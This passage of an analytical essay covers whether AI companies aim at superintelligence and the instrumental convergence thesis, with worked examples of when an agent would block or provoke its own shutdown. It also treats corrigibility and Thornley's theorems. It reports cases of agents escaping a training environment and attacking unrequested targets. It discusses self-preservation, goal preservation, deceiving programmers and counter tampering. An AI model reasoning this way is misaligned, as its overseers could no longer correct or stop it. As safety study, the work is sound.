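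How a company divides its computing power would be more useful evidence than the total. If it used a large share to automate AI research while paying customers waited for capacity, demand for its products would be a poor explanation for that choice. Companies publish little about this division. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. The figure doesn't show how much of the other 94% went to the next product and how much to something far more capable, and at present these may be the same work.

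Safe Superintelligence is an exception, because it said that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. It had raised a billion dollars by October 2024, which customer demand can't explain. Some of the money may have come from investors attracted by Sutskever's reputation and the fashionable word "superintelligence", but the company would still have had to find a use for it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic will give up

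On 30 November 2026 both companies published statements about how far and how fast they were willing to advance AI. In OpenAI's, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and national security. They proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

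OpenAI wants limits even on a perfectly aligned system, because humans may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. It has therefore declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Its position was different in May 2023, when its leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would take a global surveillance regime and that even this might not work, as the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

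But OpenAI could observe its own principles and still build a system that was superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, provided that people could monitor it and that it wasn't too far ahead of them. OpenAI leaves it to society to decide how far is too far. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Altman conceded in an accompanying post that this was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot (reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, NDTV Profit, 2026).

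Anthropic's position comes from two essays by Amodei. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. But he did not want companies to halt training. He wanted outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

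The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes more specific measures. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He wrote that full recursive self-improvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). But he rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

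It is hard to say how much Anthropic is giving up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not consider it a disaster. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people to safety work, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models. That is about 2% of its staff, based on Mowshowitz's figure of 5,300 employees.

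The 14-day wait is smaller still. Häggström, a mathematician who thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally, supposes that the point of no return is six Claude generations away. The waits would then add 84 days in total. Amodei says today's AI can't do full recursive self-improvement, so Anthropic currently loses nothing by refusing it. The refusal will be better evidence if the company keeps to it once the technique works. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

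In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". By November it was introducing new flagship models.

Pauses like these show that a company cares about something besides speed, perhaps safety, its reputation or the risk of lawsuits, but they don't show that it has given up on superintelligence. A carmaker that stops the production line after a brake failure still wants to sell cars. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has renounced the use of AI in AI research altogether, which would mean giving up its most promising route to superintelligence.

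The other companies have publicly given up less. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Doing so didn't require them to give anything up. Meta did delay its Muse model. Microsoft's restrictions on autonomy would be a sacrifice if it kept to them, since most customers would value a system more if it could work unsupervised.

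### Whether a conditional aim is still an aim

OpenAI's condition for building superintelligence is that people keep control of it. Anthropic's Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Both companies can still have the aim, because most aims have conditions. A climber who would turn back in a storm is still trying to reach the summit, and her rope, map and early start are evidence of that. But if she would set out only on a day with no clouds anywhere in the Alps, a condition that is almost never met, it would be more accurate to say that she didn't intend to climb.

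So it matters how likely the condition is to stop the company, and who decides whether it has been met. At present the companies decide for themselves. In his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he would find out in time if it couldn't. Outside evaluators might help him find out in time. Anthropic has begun to work with them, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given them as much access as an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

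Another possible condition concerns rivals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. This is almost exactly the second experiment in the table, and Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause suggest an answer. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals, so he would still have two reasons to carry on if everyone else stopped.

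Some evidence points the other way. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development so that society could catch up, according to Scientific American. A company that wanted powerful AI whatever the consequences would be unlikely to propose this. But Anthropic presumably expected development to resume once society had caught up. Rivals seem to affect how fast Anthropic develops powerful AI more than whether it develops it at all.

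### Whether Anthropic is racing too

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", and that this leads other companies to do both. He made a similar charge in January 2026 in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, where he took Amodei's "powerful AI" to mean superintelligence.

Amodei calls his justification the "race to the top". He argues that a company at the frontier can show that responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes others to copy them. For example, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but accepts that it works better for the company in the lead, and that being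 in the lead "accelerates the field".

Mowshowitz treats this as an admission of racing, which goes further than what Amodei wrote. A company that keeps up with the leaders without trying to win is not racing in the full sense, but its presence will probably still make the leaders move faster. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni note that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's call for a slower pace. In its policy writing, Anthropic goes beyond keeping up and says that democracies "must lead in AI development".

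Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, makes a harsher version of the charge in comments quoted by Common Dreams (2026). He says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He thinks Anthropic lobbies as he would expect from a company that wants to race to recursive self-improvement with as little oversight as possible. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock says he will change his mind if Anthropic lobbies for a bill that would bind it.

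### Sceptical readings

Many people suspect that talk of superintelligence is mainly marketing. An October 2026 Los Angeles Times column notes that the phrase "Company Purpose", meaning developing AI for humanity's benefit, appears 42 times in Anthropic's prospectus, which also includes a warning that the company may not achieve it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". He said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He doubts Anthropic's caution rather than its aim, so if he is right, the company is pursuing powerful AI even more eagerly than it admits.

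Warnings can sell a product as well as promises can, because saying that a machine might end the world implies that it is powerful. Wang and Soni report that in an earlier draft of the prospectus, about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body covered risks and 48 covered the business. Lawyers also include risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so the number of pages about risks is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

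A better reply to the marketing objection is that the companies don't use the word "superintelligence" as marketers would. Anthropic avoids it, and OpenAI left it out of its main plan in June 2026, even though it was preparing for the automation of AI research. The objection works better against companies that use the word freely without attaching a plan to it. Both of the critics quoted were also writing before Anthropic's training delay in November, which was at least a small sacrifice that marketing alone wouldn't require.

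Developers can try to build superintelligence without knowing how, just as alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold. The lack of a known method makes success less likely. It was also a better reason to doubt that developers were really trying at the start of 2026, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's AI research. By November, METR had found that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. This doesn't establish that current methods lead all the way to superintelligence, but it makes it reasonable for a company to act as though they might.

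A more serious problem is that the target is vague. If a company never says what would count as superintelligence, it can announce success whenever it likes, and outsiders can't tell whether its plans lead there. A vague aim can still guide action, however. Someone who wants to be rich, but has no particular sum in mind, will make different choices from someone who wants to be a monk. OpenAI has set a date for one step, an automated researcher, even though its final goal is unclear. xAI has offered nothing as definite, so there is little evidence of what it is pursuing.

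### How others act on the belief

Campaigners and some politicians already treat the aim as real. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, says that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The bill would also apply to a company that reached superintelligence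 by accident, so the case for it doesn't depend on what developers intend.

### A verdict for each company

OpenAI is very likely aiming at superintelligence, provided that people keep control of it. It has stated this aim, and it has a dated plan for a system whose main use is to make AI more capable. Even in its most cautious statement so far, it said that going on was imperative. It is much less certain how far beyond human ability OpenAI would go.

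Anthropic is very probably aiming to build what would amount to superintelligence, which it calls "powerful AI". Competition is part of the reason, but Amodei's arguments suggest that Anthropic would want to continue even if its rivals stopped, perhaps much more slowly. Confidence is fairly high about the aim and moderate about what Anthropic would do without rivals.

Safe Superintelligence has the aim too. Confidence is fairly high, although the public evidence consists mostly of what its founders have said.

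Meta is probably aiming at superintelligence in some sense (moderate confidence). It has organised itself around the word, but its plans would also suit a much less capable system, and Wang's reservations make its direction harder to predict. Microsoft is aiming at a set of powerful, restricted systems that might be superintelligent only in combination (moderate confidence). Confidence in this judgement would fall if Microsoft began to relax its limits on the systems' autonomy.

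Google DeepMind is aiming at AGI rather than superintelligence, though it foresees superintelligence and studies how to prepare for it. Confidence in this is moderate, because a laboratory that reached AGI would be well placed to continue and Google has not said that it would stop. Alibaba has said outright that it aims at superintelligence, but the main evidence is one speech by its head, and the company sells cloud computing, so confidence that the aim guides its work is low. DeepSeek has declared only AGI as its aim, and there is too little recent evidence to say whether it wants to go further. xAI may well be aiming at superintelligence, but Musk uses the word too loosely for his statements to be strong evidence, and other explanations fit the company's spending just as well.

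## The instrumental convergence thesis

The second premise of the combined argument is about systems that nobody has built yet, so their goals are unknown. Predicting their behaviour requires a method that works for many possible goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis offers one.

### Where the idea came from

Writers on AI risk credit an early example of the thesis to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In it, a machine's only purpose is to prove the Riemann hypothesis. More computing power would let it search through possible proofs faster, so it might turn the whole Earth into supercomputers. This would destroy the place where people live, even though harming them is not the machine's goal.

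Claude has since helped to find a proof without taking over the Earth's resources. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement of a formally verified proof historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), but said that rigorous human understanding was still to come. It did not announce that it had awarded its $1 million prize.

This episode neither confirms nor refutes the thesis. The only goal of Minsky's machine is the proof, but nobody has shown that proving anything is a final goal for Claude, which was helping Alpöge with an approach he had chosen. Even Minsky's machine would have a reason to seize the Earth only if that gave it a better chance of a proof than the computers it already had, after allowing for the risk that people would stop it. So a machine that found a proof without seizing anything would not be a counterexample. Nor would the thesis have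 been confirmed if Claude had asked for more computers, because it might have been copying what researchers do when they are stuck, and one case tells us little about a wide range of goals.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence about what AI can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, treats it that way in comments Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky calls the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" because he thinks the same methods could make AI better at building AI.

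The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the idea into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk about the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess and predicted that, unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

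Omohundro's argument starts from self-improvement. If a system finds a way to learn faster, it will perform better from then on, so a powerful system has a strong reason to modify itself. But a modification that accidentally changed its goals would also last, and the result could be terrible by its current goals. The system therefore has a reason to study itself and set out its goals clearly before it changes anything.

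Omohundro thought the system would end up with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Having one removes inconsistencies in the system's preferences that waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, paying for petrol and never becoming better off by their own standards. Once the system has a utility function, it has reasons to protect the function and itself, and to gather resources.

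Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the central idea but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. Most people, for example, have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but do it because failing to would get them into trouble that interfered with many other things they want. Bales and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested the whole thesis seems plausible only because people imagine AI systems as human. That is a fair complaint about the chess-playing sociopath, but Bostrom's version requires only that the system can plan.

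### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom argues that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this is true of many different goals and in many different situations. He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

The thesis therefore allows for exceptions that depend on the goal or the situation. Money, for example, is useless for some goals, and on a desert island it is useless for almost any goal. Bostrom introduces the idea more strongly, saying that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue these things, and Omohundro made a similar claim in his talk. But the formal statement uses the weaker "many", so a few unusual goals or situations can't refute it.

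Bostrom also thinks the thesis applies better to more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. But we can't use the thesis to predict exactly what they would do. For example, a superintelligent system might find ways of getting resources that no human has thought of.

### The five instrumental goals

Self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, even if it places no value on its own survival. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a robot built to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off. But a robot whose only goal was to win the current game would have no reason to survive after that game ended. An agent also has less reason to preserve itself if it has copies, since deleting one of ten identical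 programs working towards the same goal may set that goal back very little.

An agent is also more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to preserve them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. This reason applies only to final goals, since an agent should drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better means. It also doesn't apply to an agent that isn't compassionate but has the final goal of becoming so, because that agent must change its values to succeed. People sometimes do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake.

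Better reasoning and more information, which Bostrom calls cognitive enhancement, help an agent choose better actions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an exception, the goal of being as unintelligent as possible. Other exceptions are less contrived. Someone who wants to enjoy a detective novel is better off not knowing who did it, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

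Cognitive enhancement may be risky for an AI system even when it would be useful. Bales and colleagues report the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that a system might prefer not to create improved successors because it might be unable to control their goals. Omohundro saw much the same danger but expected the system to study itself and then go ahead. Who is right probably depends on how hard it is for an AI system to pass on its goals reliably. Human developers have not yet learned to do this with the systems they train.

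Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy. For a program this might mean a faster algorithm, and for a builder a stronger alloy. But it doesn't help someone whose goal is to keep an old craft going. Bostrom points out that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good reasons, because the looms threatened to make their skills obsolete. He concludes that whether a technology is better depends on the agent's own final values, with all the drawbacks included. This definition accounts for the weavers, but it makes the claim that agents have a reason to want better technology less informative, because "better" now means whatever serves the agent's goals.

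Resources are the last item, and the one most likely to bring an AI system into competition with people. Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Computing and almost all physical projects need them. They don't help a system whose goal is to do nothing, as Bales and colleagues note, or one whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Bostrom argues that even a system with modest needs would have reason to keep acquiring resources. He expects this to take a very advanced system so little effort that even a tiny benefit would make it worthwhile. The system could launch one spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, and the copies could go on to collect resources from much of the observable universe. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material to build defences around it, or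 computers to work out how best to run it.

This reasoning is much weaker for systems without such technology. Bostrom accepts that gathering more than they have may often not be worth the effort for them. He also accepts that a system with equally powerful rivals might arrive too late to claim anything, and that the strategic problems such rivals raise are not well understood. So an AI system that could barely run a shop might have little reason to expand, even if it had the same goal as a superintelligent one.

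### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the thesis is a superintelligent system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses it in his paper alongside systems that count grains of sand or calculate the decimals of pi. If the system starts out in charge of a factory, the story might go like this:

1. The system runs the factory well. Soon the factory itself is the limit, so the system looks for more money, steel and machines.
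2. It designs better machines and improves its own software, since each improvement raises all its later output.
3. It realises that its owners may switch it off or change its goal once they have enough paperclips. Either would mean far fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both.
4. The steel runs out. With good enough technology other matter will do, but people are using much of it. They are also made of it, and Bostrom notes that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources".
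5. When it has used up the Earth, it sends spacecraft to look for more material.

The system doesn't malfunction at any point, and it doesn't hate anyone. But the story makes four assumptions about it:

- It has only one goal.
- There is no upper limit on how many paperclips it wants.
- It has no competing values.
- It can act on a large scale.

Having more than one goal would not necessarily make a system safer. A system with the goals of making paperclips and staples would have to divide the steel between them, but people would lose the steel either way. To protect people, the system would need a competing value that counts against taking things from them, such as concern for their welfare or respect for their property, and that value would have to carry enough weight. If the system gave the same weight to destroying a house as to losing a thousand paperclips, it would spare the house only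 if destroying it would yield fewer than a thousand paperclips.

An upper limit on the goal may not help either. Bostrom considers a system whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips and which always picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose it has made them and assigns a 99% probability to all 32 meeting the specifications. If each round of checks and repairs removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first round raises that probability by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. Because every round raises it slightly, the system will keep checking for ever, and keep gathering resources to do so, if checking has no downside and no other action has a higher expected value.

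A small penalty for checking would change this. If the system counted each round as a loss equal to 0.05 percentage points of confidence, it would stop after two rounds, because the third would gain only 0.009. The penalty has to be part of the system's own goal, so the owner's electricity bill won't stop it unless that goal gives it some reason to limit the bill. A limited goal is therefore much safer when it includes even a slight penalty for using resources.

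The assumption about acting on a large scale has drawn a different objection. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program could never start to resist its operators, however much computing power it had. The program searches through chess moves, and its goal has meaning only within that search. Unplugging the computer isn't a position on the board, so the program can't prefer or avoid it.

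This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that computing power alone isn't enough. But Omohundro was describing a system that models the world outside the board and chooses actions in it. The language-model agent in Andon Labs' vending-machine test is a little closer to such a system, though it is far from able to take over a steel industry.

A related assumption is that the goal refers to an outcome in the world rather than to a record of it. Omohundro points out that a chess robot might keep a count of its wins in its memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can change the number without ever playing. Similarly, a system whose goal was a high reading on a paperclip counter might tamper with the counter instead of making paperclips. It could still have a reason to stop people from resetting the counter, so it wouldn't necessarily be harmless.

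### From what is useful to what an agent will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, and Thorstad argues that the inference fails.

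Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The reasoning can be put in simple terms. Let *g* be how much the stolen money would help with an agent's other goals, and let *c* be how strongly the agent objects to the robbery itself, measured on the same scale. An agent that weighs one against the other will rob the bank only if

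*g* > *c*

Goal Realization tells us that *g* is greater than zero. It tells us nothing about *c*, so it can't tell us whether the agent will rob the bank. (An agent that treated the rule against theft as absolute wouldn't weigh the two at all.)

Thorstad does pursue money in other ways, and says he very much hopes to be paid monthly. So the example is compatible with a weak form of Goal Pursuit, in which agents get useful things by acceptable means. But that form gives little reason for alarm, because an AI system could earn money honestly and rent computers with it without resisting anyone. The second premise requires agents that would do things people object to. The argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that they would go far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

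Defenders of the thesis can reply that a paperclip maximiser lacks Thorstad's scruples. If an agent has no competing values, *c* is zero, and any gain is a sufficient reason to rob the bank. Bostrom stresses that an artificial mind need not care even slightly about anything that evolved creatures care about. Only practical risks, such as being caught or switched off, would hold such an agent back.

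Those risks might make it behave well for a long time. Bostrom describes a system that cooperates with humans because doing so serves its goal of calculating decimals of pi. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". A system with real concern for people would still have a reason not to destroy them.

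This reply succeeds for an agent without competing values, but it doesn't show that developers will build one. In 2012, Bostrom thought that simple goals would be easier to give an AI system than human-like values. Few people then expected developers to start by training their systems on vast amounts of human writing, and his claim is less obvious now. Bales and colleagues report Goertzel's point that the goals of real systems will depend on their developers' intentions, their training and the limits of the technology. If those goals usually include some regard for people, Goal Realization could be true of most possible goals even though the systems people actually build wouldn't rob the bank.

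## Why an agent might resist being switched off or changed

Self-preservation and the preservation of final goals are the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list that bear most directly on the second premise, because either could lead a system to oppose its operators. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the case for self-preservation: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

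### A numerical example

Suppose an agent has one task and will succeed with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first, in which case the task fails. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

It could instead block the switch. This takes time and effort, so its chance of success while running falls to 0.85, but the operators can no longer stop it. Since 0.85 is more than 0.72, an agent that cares only about the task will block the switch.

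This assumes that the agent knows about the switch, can block it and chooses whatever makes success most likely. Shutdown also has to be likely enough. If the chance of shutdown were 5%, leaving the switch alone would give a 0.855 chance of success, and blocking it would not be worth the effort. The task also has to depend on this particular agent. If the operators would finish the job themselves more than 65% of the time after switching the agent off, it would do better to allow the shutdown.

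Now suppose the agent also values compliance enough to count blocking the switch as a loss of 0.2. Blocking is then worth 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65, which is less than 0.72, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It is as capable as before and wants to finish the task just as much. In the bank robbery example's notation, *g* is 0.13 and *c* is 0.2.

This version assumes that the agent's dislike of blocking is strong enough and covers any method of blocking the agent might find. A fixed dislike may be too weak when a task is more important. If the next task matters twice as much to the agent, blocking is worth 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5 and complying is worth 1.44, so the agent blocks the switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, cites an argument by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon that the penalty for evading shutdown "should be infinitely larger" than the value of any task. But an agent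 with an infinite penalty would give up any amount of success to make evasion even slightly less likely, so it might never do its work.

### Corrigibility

A penalty for blocking the switch is one way of trying to make an agent corrigible, or ready to let its operators correct it, alter it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

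- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

An agent could shut down whenever its programmers asked and still not be corrigible. For example, it might already have started a copy of itself on another computer.

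Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties can produce corrigibility. An agent penalized for deception may still benefit from its programmers' false beliefs, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that its definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, instead of redesigning the toaster. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist.

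This is a good objection to relying on a penalty when an agent would otherwise want to deceive people. It is weaker when the agent cares about what the penalty is meant to protect. A witness who fears only a perjury charge will look for misleading answers that are technically true, whereas an honest witness won't. But developers would then have to train an agent that cares in this way, and be able to tell it apart from one that only fears the penalty.

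Developers could also reward the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent has an incentive to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent has an incentive to get them to press it. In the second case, the agent might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into shutting it down.

The earlier example shows how narrow the safe range can be. Let *r* be the value that the agent places on shutting down when its operators press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.72 + 0.2*r*, and blocking it is still worth 0.85, so the agent blocks it if *r* is below 0.65. If the agent could also provoke its operators into pressing the button, without losing any value by doing so, it would do so if *r* were above 0.9. It would then leave the button alone only if *r* were between 0.65 and 0.9.

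That range exists only because blocking the button takes effort. If it took none, blocking would be worth 0.9, and only a reward of exactly 0.9 would remove both incentives. A more capable agent will probably need less effort to block the button, so the safe range will probably shrink as the agent improves. The right reward also depends on how well the agent expects to do at its task, so it would have to change whenever the task did. Even then, the agent would only be indifferent to the button and would have no reason to repair it if it broke. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal yet met all their requirements.

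### The off-switch game

In the numerical example, the agent learns nothing from a shutdown, as if it were a power cut. But people usually switch a machine off for a reason, and an agent that wanted to serve their interests would treat their decision as evidence about what is best for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, build a simple game around this idea. A robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for a human, but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

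Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −8 to the human, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

If the human always makes the right choice, the robot does better to let the human decide whether to switch it off, because the human has information the robot lacks. The human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

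People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.5 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.5 × (−8) × *e* = 5 − 9*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 4/9, so the robot will defer to someone who is wrong up to about 44% of the time. (In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which is kinder to the human than a fixed error rate.)

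A robot that is already fairly confident the action is good tolerates much less error. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −8, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 44% of the time |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8% of the time |
| 99% | 9.82 | 0.8% of the time |
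| 100% | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain about what the human wants has nothing to learn from the human. Deferring does no harm if the human is perfectly reliable, but if the human might make a mistake, the robot does better to act at once. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by itself, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

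A robot can be certain and wrong. It may also grow more confident as it watches people and learns what they like, while they keep making mistakes at the same rate. It would then become less willing to defer to them, which would be safe only if its growing confidence were justified.

The game also assumes that the robot's final goal is to do what is best for the human. A paperclip maximiser might also be unsure what people want, but it would have no reason to find out unless the answer affected the number of paperclips. So the game describes a kind of agent that developers could try to build, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

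Even a robot that tries to serve people may resist being switched off if it is uncertain about how to achieve its goal but not about whether the goal is right. Soares and colleagues raised this problem a year before the game appeared. They imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting that if it does something alarming, they can correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The system doesn't yet know what satisfies people most, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it accepts evidence on that question. But it resists if the programmers try to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because turning it off would leave people less satisfied by the measure they gave it.

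### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks which assumptions about an agent are enough to make it interfere with its shutdown button. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Google DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero easily meets the first two conditions because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down. The problem arises for agents that know they can be shut down and can influence whether that happens.

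His first theorem concerns an agent with three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Preventing lowers the probability of a press and causing raises it, and neither has any other effect on what happens later. He makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
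- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it finds equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

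Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects afterwards. Roughly, the proof is that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself, so it compares the options only by how likely they make each outcome. In the first case, preventing the press makes the outcome it prefers more likely, and by the last assumption it wants that.

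This result is not very surprising, since an agent that prefers to keep running and has nothing against tampering will tamper. The theorem does not establish whether the agent prefers to keep running.

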